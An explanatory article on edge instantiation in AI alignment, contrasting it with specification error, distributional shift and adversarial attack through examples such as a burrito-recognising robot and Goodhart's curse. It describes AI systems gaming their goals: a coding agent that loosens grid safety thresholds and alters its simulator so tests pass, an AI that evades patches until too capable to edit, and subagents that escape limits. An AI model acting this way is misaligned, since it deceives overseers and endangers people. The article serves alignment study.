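# Edge instantiation compared with specification error, distributional shift and adversarial attack

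## Learned goals and four ways they go wrong

Edge instantiation is a failure of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that search for the best way to meet a goal. The search ends at an extreme, atypical case that scores very well but that the people who set the goal did not want. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Three better-known problems are closely related. Specification error occurs when the makers state the wrong goal. Distributional shift occurs when the world in which a system works differs from the one it learned in. In an adversarial attack, an outsider looks for inputs that make the system fail; the ability to withstand this is called adversarial robustness. Any of the four can cause the same kind of accident, in which a system competently delivers something nobody asked for. People therefore mix up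 the names, and someone who misnames a failure is likely to choose the wrong fix.

### How a system learns a concept

Image classifiers learn to recognize cats from examples rather than from a written definition. The usual method is supervised learning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A training algorithm receives labeled examples and adjusts a model to minimize the loss, a numerical measure of the model's mistakes. The task is classification if the labels are categories and regression if they are numbers. Developers usually test the model before they release it.

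Suppose the owner of a small restaurant wants her kitchen robot to recognise burritos. She puts forty items in front of its sensors and labels each one. Twenty-five are burritos from her own kitchen, and the other fifteen include a taco, a sandwich, a spring roll and a rolled-up dishcloth. The robot measures shape, length, weight, temperature and surface colour, and training produces a rule based on those measurements, roughly "a warm, closed cylinder, fifteen to twenty centimetres long, with a pale wheat-coloured skin". That rule is the robot's learned concept. It can give a yes or no, or a score for how good a burrito each item is.

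The rule contains nothing about food. None of the fifteen counter-examples was an inedible warm, wheat-coloured cylinder of the right length, so training gave the robot no reason to add "edible" to its rule.

Now suppose the owner checks the rule against 200 further items from her kitchen, and it agrees with her on 196 of them. It is tempting to conclude that the robot is 98 percent accurate about burritos. Strictly, it is 98 percent accurate about the things that turn up in her kitchen. Write D for the training distribution, the mix of cases from which the robot learned the concept and on which the owner measured its accuracy. If h is the learned rule and c is the correct labelling, the error of h is

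$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,h(x) \neq c(x)\,],$$

that is, the chance that the rule misjudges an item x drawn at random from D. Leave out the subscript and the number has no meaning.

This matters a lot for cases that are rare in D. If D(R) is the probability that a random draw from D lands in a group of items R, then mistakes inside R can add at most D(R) to the error. If wheat-coloured cylinders of warm wax make up one in a million of the items in D, the rule can misjudge every one of them and lose at most 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. A test of two hundred or even two thousand items will almost certainly not reveal the problem.

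Errors remain inside D too. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that approximation, estimation and optimisation errors guarantee some departure from the intended objective, however well the developers specified it. In the kitchen, the robot's model may be unable to express the right rule (approximation), forty items are a small sample (estimation), and training may stop before it reaches the best rule available (optimisation). These errors create a gap between the objective developers state and what the system ends up with. The paper also argues that developers cannot in practice translate their intent perfectly into a formal objective, which leaves an earlier gap between what people want and what they state.

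### From concept to goal

So far the robot only sorts what comes down the counter, and a modest error rate on the usual items causes minor problems. The concept becomes a goal once the robot starts looking for things that satisfy it.

Developers of language models take this step routinely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies reward models, which are trained to predict which of two options a human will prefer. A developer can generate many answers to a question and keep the one the reward model scores highest, which is called best-of-n sampling. Or the developer can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial which outputs get more reward. Either way, a learned concept, "an answer people like", determines what the system produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this kind of training commonly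 pushes a language model towards outputs that satisfy the checker without matching the aims of the training.

To describe what can go wrong, it helps to have three more pieces of notation. The intended value V(x) is how good an option x really is by the lights of the people who set the goal. The score U(x) is how good x is according to the system's learned or stated goal. The option set A is everything that the system, or whoever picks the case, could choose from. A system that searches for the highest score then selects

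$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in A} U(x),$$

the member of A with the largest U. V does not appear in this expression. Neither does D: the accuracy figure described random draws from the kitchen, and x* is not a random draw from anything.

People tend to overlook the option set. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains how this happens. A programmer considers some set of options, sees that the best of them by U is also good by V, and concludes that a system which maximises U will do good things. But the system searches a larger set, which also contains an option the programmer never considered, with a higher U and a much lower V. Our restaurant owner may have a dozen recipes in mind when she thinks about what the robot could cook, but the robot can combine anything in the storeroom, in any quantity, and perhaps anything in the cleaning cupboard.

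Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which we care about two things, happiness x and beauty y, so that V = x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so we maximise U = x instead. Resources are limited, and the options are the non-negative pairs with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best option by V is an even split, with x and y both about 3.32 and V about 6.64. The best option by U puts everything into happiness, with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so V is only about 4.25. Moving to that option lowers V for someone who began at (3, 3), where V = 6. It raises V slightly for someone who began at (2, 2), where V = 4, because beauty cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss. Whether maximising U does harm therefore depends on the option set and the starting point as well as on the gap between U and V.

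### One kitchen, four failures

**Specification error: the stated goal differs from the intended one.** The owner tells the robot to maximise the number of burritos sold, but she wants customers to be fed. At opening time the robot sells the whole day's stock to a caterer across town, who has over-ordered and will throw half of it away. At noon it turns away the lunch queue. The burritos are all ordinary, and a robot with a flawless concept of a burrito would do the same, because the mistake was to specify burritos sold instead of customers fed.

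*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the same test to distinguish this class of accident, in which a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Its example is an office cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its vision so that it finds none. If it is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, since the objective gives the vase no weight.

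**Distributional shift** occurs when the cases met in use differ from the cases met in training. Suppose the owner's instruction is now correct, and the robot only checks each burrito before it goes out. Then her usual tortilla supplier closes, and the new supplier's tortillas are green because they are made with spinach. The robot throws good burritos away. Nobody chose the green tortillas to fool the robot or to earn a high score.

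Researchers classify such changes by what has changed. The spinach tortillas are a covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the right verdict on any given input stays the same. If the new supplier's deliveries contain more crushed and split burritos, that is a label shift, in which the share of bad items changes but their appearance does not. If the new beans look like the old ones but spoil within a day, that is a concept shift, because burritos that look the same as before should now be rejected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), which works through this classification, gives the example of a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ from what its designers expected. Amodei and colleagues treat distributional shift as a different kind of accident from the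 box and the vase, because the designers may have specified the correct objective and the system still decides badly when its training data did not prepare it. They worry most about silent bad decisions, where the system gives no sign that it is unprepared.

**In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately chooses inputs to cause errors.** Suppose the old supplier is back. A prankster replaces the filling of a real burrito with plaster, seals and warms it, and slips it onto the counter. Its shape, length, weight, temperature and colour are all right, so the robot serves it.

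NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The prankster's goal is what NIST calls an integrity violation, which means making the system work against its intended objective and in favour of the attacker's. His capability is control over the items that the robot judges. If he has a copy of the robot's rule and its training data, the attack is white-box. If he can only put things on the counter and watch what the robot accepts, it is black-box, which takes more patience but requires much less access. In the textbook attack at this stage, the attacker alters an item slightly, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, and the model's verdict flips. With the plaster burrito, the prankster instead changed what the item was and kept the verdict the same. Both attackers deliberately look for a case where the learned concept doesn't match the truth.

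**In edge instantiation, a search for the highest score ends at an extreme, atypical case that the people who set the goal did not want.** The owner asks for the best burrito the robot can make, which is what she wants, and this time there is no prankster or new supplier. The robot searches every recipe it can make for the highest burrito score. Real burritos sag, leak and char in patches, and each of these irregularities lowers the score slightly because the dishcloth and the sandwich were irregular too. The highest-scoring recipe is one no cook has ever made, a perfectly even tortilla wrapped around set wax, which holds its shape and warmth better than beans do.

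The wax cylinder is a false positive, an option that the learned concept accepts although it is not a burrito. Had the storeroom held no wax, the top-scoring option might have been nine layers of tortilla around a spoonful of beans, baked until rigid. That is arguably a genuine burrito, but an extreme one that nobody wants to eat. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* covers both outcomes in its definition: people may see the top-scoring option as "a very unnatural instance of X, or not an X at all". The article calls the problem hypothesised and is mainly about AI systems much more capable than a kitchen robot. It also argues that the odd result is more than bad luck with a vague instruction, since a recipe picked at random from everything the robot accepts might well have been a normal burrito.

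The wax burrito is much like the plaster one. If the fillings were swapped, the robot's own search could have arrived at exactly the object that the prankster made. To tell the failures apart, we have to know how the object got onto the counter as well as what is wrong with it.

| Failure | Where U and V part | What brings the bad case before the system |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | In the stated goal itself, on ordinary cases as well as odd ones | Normal pursuit of the goal |
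| Distributional shift | On cases that were rare or absent in training | A change in the world that nobody aimed at the system |
| Adversarial attack | Wherever the learned concept makes an exploitable error | An outsider who looks for such errors |
| Edge instantiation | Among the highest scores, far from typical cases | The system's own search for the highest score |

Not everyone would separate these failures into four rows. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a post about how an AI agent might notice that its plan has gone astray, says edge instantiation happens when the objective is "imperfectly specified", which would merge the last row with the first. Google DeepMind (2025) uses the name specification gaming for an AI that achieves its goal in a way the human did not intend, and that description fits the wax burrito about as well as it fits the deal with the caterer. One reader of the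 post denied any structural difference between a clever unexpected solution and an exploited loophole, arguing that which name we use depends on whether we like the result. The author replied that the difference is whether the plan exploits a gap between the specified goal and the actual one. The robot cannot check this itself because it has only U, and the answer also depends on V.

The boundaries between the other categories are also disputed. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the ways a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise it. They link the variant closest to edge instantiation with prediction outside the sample, which is a problem of distributional shift. They treat adversarial cases as a separate category, but add that the forms often occur together. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that spammers and fraudsters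 may cause a shift on purpose to evade a detector, so a single event can be both a distributional shift and an adversarial attack. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* argues that an AI which adjusts the world to maximise its own learned features faces "the standard problem of adversarial examples", even without an attacker. The following sections examine the search that produces the wax burrito, then test these boundaries pair by pair.

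## How choosing the highest-scoring case selects an atypical one

The wax burrito scored highest of all the recipes the robot could make. Edge instantiation is the claim that the highest-scoring option will usually be strange, and that a slightly more careful goal will usually lead to a different strange option. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the idea on Arbital in terms of utility functions, which give every outcome a number, as our U does. He proposed that for most utility functions people might write down or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the option set and looks like a weird extreme to us.

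### From perverse instantiation to edge instantiation

Edge instantiation narrows an older idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called perverse instantiation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* explains perverse instantiation as an AI satisfying its final goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. If we ask the AI to make a person smile, it might paralyse the face into a constant smile. If we then ask it to make us happy, it might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains.

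Perverse instantiation covers any way of satisfying a goal that the people who set it would reject. An unforeseen maximum is more specific, since the rejected option must also score highest under U. For example, in a 2009 talk, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how much better it becomes at compressing what its senses record, and he expected such an AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that it would build a device to encrypt long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The encrypted stream would look random and be incompressible until the AI had the key, and would then compress to almost nothing, a larger improvement than any work of science could provide.

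Edge instantiation is a special case of the unforeseen maximum. It adds a prediction about where in the option set the maximum will be.

### Why the maximum lies at an edge

Suppose the score rises with some quantity, such as the number of burritos on the counter. An option in the middle of the set can't be the best one, because another option has slightly more burritos. The search therefore continues until it reaches a limit, such as when the tortillas or counter space run out, or when what the robot makes no longer fits the learned concept of a burrito. Reaching that limit is harmless in itself, and may even be what the owner asked for, but what happens to everything else in the process causes trouble.

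Stuart Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, we may dislike the result very much.

This happens because the variables compete for resources. Resources used on the n − k unmentioned variables are unavailable for the k variables in U, so the best-scoring option uses as little as possible on the unmentioned ones. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, n was 2 and k was 1, and beauty fell to zero because any beauty would have reduced happiness. An unmentioned variable that doesn't compete with the others is less likely to be pushed to an extreme, because changing it doesn't affect U. That is why Russell wrote "often" rather than "always", and there is now a theorem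 about when unmentioned features are sacrificed.

The best-known illustration comes from a proposal in Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) for making very intelligent machines love people. Hibbard suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they had learned into far more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces.

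A little arithmetic shows why the faces would be tiny. Suppose an AI maximises the number of smiling faces and has a fixed mass M of material. A face of width w needs a mass proportional to w³, so the number of faces is

$$N = \frac{M}{c\,w^{3}},$$

where c is a constant. The goal contains no preference about width, and yet it determines the width completely. Halving w gives eight times as many faces, and shrinking a face from 20 centimetres to 20 nanometres gives 10²¹ times as many. The shrinking ends at the smallest object that the AI can make and the concept still accepts.

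The story is a little unfair to Hibbard, who never proposed counting smiles. In his article, he even warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, since that might reward the machine for the deaths of unhappy people. This is also a good example of edge instantiation. An average doesn't measure how many people are alive, so a search for the highest average can reduce that number.

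### Three patches for a cauldron

A natural response is to fix the goal, which Arbital tests on a version of the sorcerer's apprentice. You tell an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add about four buckets of water and stop, but it floods the workplace. In the simplest version, the agent's utility function rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so four thousand buckets score higher than four.

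The first patch forbids the agent from moving more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent stays under the limit by building other agents, which build more agents, and together they flood the workplace. The limit ruled out only the plan you had foreseen, so the search selected the best plan that remained.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a longer example of this pattern. An AI whose goal is to produce human happiness at first tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Its programmers give it more computing power, which lets it consider heroin, and it starts planning how to give people the drug. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which it gives someone heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers inventing a new one. After they penalise all forcible drugging by machines, it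 considers paying humans to drug people, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take drugs voluntarily. Each patch appears to work until the AI's abilities next increase. Eventually the AI is too capable for anyone to edit, and it then notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

Suppose option X₁ maximises the first goal, U₁, and the programmers add a penalty P₁, making the new goal U₂ = U₁ + P₁. The penalty lowers the score of X₁, but U₂ still rewards the features that made X₁ score so well. Options very similar to X₁ share those features, and some fall just outside the penalty. The new maximum is therefore likely to be one of these, which is why the story keeps repeating.

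The article lists conditions for this argument to hold. The system has to choose options for their consequences, or run some other search in which neighbours of a blocked option can meet the same criterion. The domain has to be so rich that nobody can list all the neighbours. And the system must lack an exact definition of what we value in that domain. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because if you forbid the centre square, no other square is almost the centre. Chess has too many positions for anyone to list, but it fails the third condition because its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of good play.

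One commenter, whom the article's author addresses as Paul, largely accepted the argument but thought that reasonable developers would not build a system that maximises X minus some improvised penalties, because the approach looks doomed. Many AI researchers who deny that there is a problem may not expect advanced systems to pursue explicit goals. The author answered that even systems designed to do what their overseers approve of would probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options. If so, avoiding an explicit list of goals and penalties would not be enough to prevent the problem. The cauldron example can't resolve this disagreement, which is about what people will build.

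The second patch removes the reward for extra water. Yudkowsky, in *AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk, writes the goal as

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty.} \end{cases}$$

Four thousand buckets of water now score no higher than four. But no plan is certain to succeed, so the agent ranks plans by expected utility, which for this goal is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. Suppose the modest plan has a 99.9 percent chance of success. If the agent makes many subagents that repeatedly fill the cauldron, in case one breaks down or someone removes water, the chance rises to 99.99 percent. The gain in expected utility is only 0.0009, but U has no penalty for the extra subagents, so the agent prefers this plan.

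For the third patch, we make the agent a satisficer by telling it to stop maximising and accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. It doesn't prefer the flood, but it would accept it, because 0.9999 is also above 0.999. What it does depends on which acceptable plan it receives first, and that depends on another part of the system. Arbital gives the example of a routine that proposes plans while minimising disk space. If "fill the room with water" takes less space to write down than "add four buckets and shut down safely", the agent receives the flood plan. The agent may also find that building a second agent that maximises is an easy way to reach 0.999, and nothing in its instructions requires the second agent to be a satisficer too.

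All three patches fail if the agent can build copies of itself, which is a strong assumption. A robot that can only carry buckets would be quite safe under the 50-kilogram limit. The cauldron example therefore shows only that a patch that works on a small option set may stop working when the set grows. The third patch also shows that "don't try so hard" is difficult to turn into an instruction, because one maximising stage is enough to bring back the extreme plan. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary options, is an attempt to do better.

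### Genuine extremes and false positives

The definition covers two outcomes, an unnatural X and no X at all, which need different remedies. In the flooded workshop, the agent was right that the cauldron was full, so a better concept of "full" would not have prevented the flood. The result is an extreme but genuine case of a full cauldron, which lacks good qualities that ordinary cases have, such as a dry floor.

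The molecular smiley face is a false positive, like the wax burrito. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that the example requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn that difference.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that telling two things apart is a different task from deciding which of them belong to a category. Suppose the training examples of smiles are photographs of smiling people, and the counter-examples are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A concept that includes molecular smiley faces fits all of these labels, and so does one that excludes them. An AI may detect that a molecular face is small and made of different material, but its training gives it no reason to exclude the face on those grounds.

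Counting makes the gap vivid. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept divides the images into those it accepts and those it rejects, and there are

$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536}}$$

ways to do this. Each new labelled image cuts the number of remaining concepts in half. After a million labels, the exponent has fallen from 2^65,536 to 2^65,536 minus a million, which is hardly a change. The learner's own preference among rules that fit, its inductive bias, has to do the rest.

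The count proves that labels alone can't determine which rule a learner adopts. It doesn't prove that a real learner would adopt a bad one, since a sensible inductive bias might exclude the molecular faces on its own. Hibbard was also right that training can separate smiley faces from human ones if someone thinks to include smiley faces among the counter-examples. But people can overlook a counter-example they need, like the owner of our restaurant, who included a dishcloth but didn't think of wax.

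Earlier in the argument, Yudkowsky had claimed that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a machine trained on faces, voices and body language. Hibbard (2003) replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that a truly intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which human happiness means a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that it would never occur to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

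Hibbard is right if that richer model of happiness replaces the machine's original goal. But if the machine uses the model only to predict which actions will score well under the original goal, it can know exactly what we meant and still build the mannequins. Arbital lists this second possibility among the premises of edge instantiation as the orthogonality thesis, which holds, roughly, that intelligence alone doesn't make a system pursue what its makers meant.

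*Magical Categories* then assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI's concept covers exactly the human facial expressions that Hibbard would label as smiles. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work well. Once it has advanced technology, it could take a person's face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies. Because the concept is assumed to contain no error, these faces are genuine but extreme members of it, as are Bostrom's paralysed faces.

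Better recognition would therefore remove the mannequins but leave the wired faces. The border between the two groups is not always sharp, because whether an object counts as a smile depends partly on why we are asking. As the essay observes, someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Similarly, a food historian might accept the burrito with nine layers of tortilla as a burrito, while a hungry customer might not.

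### The optimizer's curse

In both the wax burrito and the wired face, U is far higher than V. Decision analysts studied what happens when people choose the option with the highest estimate, well before anyone applied the question to AI. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that we should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average).

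*Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a simple example. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and we estimate each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so we can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Choosing the highest estimate creates this bias even though each estimate is unbiased.

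Here the disappointment does no harm because the options are equally good. Arbital's article on Goodhart's curse describes a case in which relying on the highest estimate leads to a bad choice. Five options are worth $10 each, and our estimates of their values have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and our estimates of those have a standard deviation of $100.

How often does a bad option win? The highest of the five good estimates averages about $12.33 and rarely strays far from that. A single bad estimate falls below $12.33 with probability Φ(0.323) ≈ 0.627, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.323 is the distance from −20 to 12.33 in units of 100. All five bad estimates have to fall below it for a good option to win, so

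$$\Pr(\text{a bad option wins}) \approx 1 - 0.627^{5} \approx 0.90.$$

About nine times in ten, we choose an option that loses $20. When we do, its estimated value averages about $108. Choosing the highest estimate gives an average true value of about −$17, compared with −$5 for an option chosen at random. A longer list makes the result worse, and with fifty bad options instead of five, we choose a good one less than once in a billion attempts.

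This example shows why a search over a learned concept tends to select atypical cases. The concept was learned from many ordinary burritos, so its errors about them are small, like the errors for the five good options. The training examples included no wax cylinders, so the score for one may be much too high or much too low. If the score is too low, the robot never makes the object and nobody discovers the error, but if it is too high, the object goes to the top of the list. A robot that adjusts a single recipe in small steps, always in the direction that raises the score, will also move towards the overestimates.

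Statisticians have a remedy. As the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes, Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which we start from a prior, a belief about what such options are usually worth, and trust noisy estimates less. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20. An estimate y with standard deviation σ then becomes

$$\frac{20^{2}}{20^{2}+\sigma^{2}}\; y.$$

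The bad option's estimate shrinks from $108 to about $4 because σ is 100. The good option's estimate barely changes, from $12.33 to about $12, so the good option wins. The remedy works as long as we know how noisy each estimate is. If we wrongly believe that σ is 10 for one of the bad options, its $108 estimate shrinks only to $86 and that option wins again. A system that searches millions of options will find the ones whose uncertainty it has most underestimated.

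### When the highest score still helps

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise the measure. Yudkowsky combined this with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. A system that optimises U, even without working against V, tends to find the cases where U is too high relative to V. How much V we lose as a result varies enormously. Scott Garrabrant distinguished several ways in which the curse operates, and Manheim and Garrabrant later formalised four.

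The mildest form of Goodhart's curse is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Garrabrant lets the intended value V and an error X be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and sets the score U = V + X. An option with score U then has an expected intended value of U/2. This expected value rises with the score, so we should still choose the highest-scoring option we can find.

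Extremal Goodhart, the variant that resembles edge instantiation, occurs when the usual relationship between U and V no longer holds at very high scores. In Garrabrant's simplest example, U is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and V is the remainder when we divide U by 1,000. V therefore equals U except when U is 1,000, where V is 0. The correlation between the two is 0.994, so anyone who tested U on a random sample would think it an excellent measure of V.

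Suppose that in each example we draw a number of options at random and keep the one with the highest U. The averages are as follows.

| Options drawn | Normal example: U | Normal example: V | Bounded example: U | Bounded example: V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 910 | 900 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 991 | 896 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 999 | 367 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

More searching always helps in the normal example, but in the bounded example it helps only at first, because larger searches start to find the single bad option. A search of 10,000 draws almost always finds it. Someone who had tried only the smaller searches would have had no warning.

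Garrabrant gives a more natural version of the bad option at the top. U and V are correlated normal variables, and physical limits rule out every combination outside a large disc centred on zero. Most options lie well inside the disc, where a high U goes with a high V, so a moderate search improves both. A long enough search reaches the edge of the disc, where the point with the highest U has V equal to zero. The shape of the option set then determines the result, rather than the correlation.

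Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relationship can fail at the extremes. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the measure was a simplification that worked well enough on the cases people had observed. For example, a curve may look straight over a short range, but a straight line fitted to that range will be increasingly wrong further out. In the second, a change in regime, the relationship itself is different in the extreme region. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, which changes the link between its reading and the damage.

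The wax burrito is a case of model insufficiency, because "warm, wheat-coloured cylinder" was a good enough simplification while everything that fit it was food. Human height gives an example of a change in regime. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

The other two variants involve more than selection. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the target, like a teacher who raises recorded grades without teaching the pupils anything more. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits the measure. For example, if a company rewards programmers for lines of code, one of them may write a script that produces useless lines. Garrabrant notes that such an agent needs to corrupt the measure only at its highest values, because the company discards everything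 else when it selects.

Arbital's article on Goodhart's curse says that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions that separate the harmless result from the harmful one, but it offers the smile example as a hint. If an AI maximised true happiness (V), people would smile more than they do now, so the best option by V also does fairly well by smiles (U). But the best option by U fills the universe with molecular smiley faces and contains no happiness. U can therefore be a good sign of V across ordinary options and at V's own peak, and still have its highest peak at an option that is worthless by V.

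*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives part of the missing answer for the case in which U is V plus an independent error. We can optimise as hard as we like if the error is light-tailed, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, but we should stop early if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that they are much more common. U can be very large because either V or the error is very large. When errors are heavy-tailed, the error is far more likely to be the cause, so the highest-scoring option tends to have an ordinary V and a huge error.

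This result doesn't cover Garrabrant's bounded example, because its one error occurs exactly where V would otherwise have been highest. The whole analysis applies only to systems that search a large set for the highest U, and the researcher Alex Turner argues that capable agents need not do this. For systems that do, the critical quantity is how wrong the learned concept can be about unlabelled cases.

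## Edge instantiation and a wrongly specified goal

The owner who finds wax on her counter may well conclude that she gave the robot the wrong goal. If she is right, edge instantiation is just another name for specification error, and she only needs to write a better goal.

### The argument that they are the same

Writers disagree about how far a stated goal has to differ from the intended one before it counts as a specification error. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, goal misspecification means that a developer or user gives a model an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, and the model behaves in ways nobody intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student does well on an assignment by copying. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of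 Large Models* (2026) gives the strictest definition, counting a reward as misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently than the developers' true objective would.

Under the strict definition, the argument is very short. Let x* be the option that the search selects and x° an ordinary option that the goal's authors would have preferred. The search selected x* because nothing scores higher, so

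$$V(x^{\circ}) > V(x^{*}) \quad \text{but} \quad U(x^{*}) \ge U(x^{\circ}).$$

U ranks the two options in the wrong order, or at best ties them, so the goal was misspecified. Conversely, if U kept V's order over the whole option set, the top-scoring option would also be the best by V, and we wouldn't need to limit how hard the system searches.

This argument is sound, and the people who worry most about edge instantiation accept it. Jeremy Gillen's post *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, which proposes checking a plan against goals held back from the optimiser, ties edge instantiation to an imperfectly specified objective. Arbital describes a system that optimises U as seeking out what we would regard as errors in the definition of U. Its article on edge instantiation also assumes that human values are complex, and argues that if they were simple enough to write down in full, the most extreme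 strategy would be exactly what we wanted.

But the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because almost every goal anyone has written is misspecified under the strict definition. A goal is misspecified if it ranks a single pair of options in the wrong order, even if both are terrible and no system would choose either. Chess is a rare exception, since a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss covers everything a player wants from the game. For most other tasks, the definition doesn't distinguish goals that fail from goals that work well for years.

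Whether a goal counts as wrongly specified also depends on which options the system can reach. In Garrabrant's bounded example, the score equalled the intended value for a thousand options and failed for one. The score is a perfect specification for a system that can't reach that one option, but the same score becomes misspecified once the system can reach it.

### When the error appears and what removes it

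Defenders of the distinction can therefore grant that every case of edge instantiation involves a goal that is wrong somewhere, but argue that the location of the error matters. When the robot sold the day's stock to the caterer, it chose between two ordinary uses for a restaurant's burritos, and its goal ranked them wrongly. The owner could have found the mistake by comparing two ordinary days. With the wax burrito, the score might match her judgment of every burrito she has ever seen and be wrong only for objects that nobody makes until a search finds them.

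The severity of the result does not reliably distinguish these failures, because a slight mistake in a goal can do serious harm even when the option set contains nothing exotic. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, gives an example with only three states. An agent receives no reward in a common state. From there it can move to an instrumental state with a reward of −1, then to a terminal state with a reward of M, and then back to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε.

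If M = 100 and ε = 1/100, an agent that keeps moving needs about 102 steps for each round and earns 99 points, or 0.97 a step. Suppose the designer gives the instrumental state 5 points instead of −1 because it lies on the way to the goal. Under the new reward, completing rounds scores about 1.03 a step, but waiting in the instrumental state scores 5. The agent therefore waits there forever, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst average possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

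Van Roy retells a similar case, from an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. People compared short clips of play, and researchers fitted a reward function to their choices. The agent they trained on it climbed a ladder that leads towards a key, and stalled at the top. The ladder is an ordinary part of the game, and anyone who compared standing there with fetching the key would catch the mistake, though one could call staying there forever extreme. In the three-state version, correcting a single number removes the mistake.

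*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a failure that is much harder to correct. A utility company asks a coding agent to maintain the software that runs an energy grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the outage count, and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that did nothing would leave the grid as safe as before, and one that made random changes would struggle to get any of them accepted. The company can patch the reward after seeing this trick, but it can't list all the others in advance.

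The paper turns this into a theorem about how much information a safe goal must contain. It compares the result of optimisation with two baselines. One is a policy chosen in complete ignorance, like a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The other is a superintelligent agent that maximises a goal unrelated to ours, which could rearrange the world into something we would hate. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold t somewhere between the two. To stay above t while it maximises U, a fully capable agent needs a U that carries at least

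$$\frac{1}{p}\left[\,t\log_2\frac{t}{q}+(1-t)\log_2\frac{1-t}{1-q}\,\right]$$

bits of information about V. Here q is a number slightly above what the unrelated goal would achieve, and p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome.

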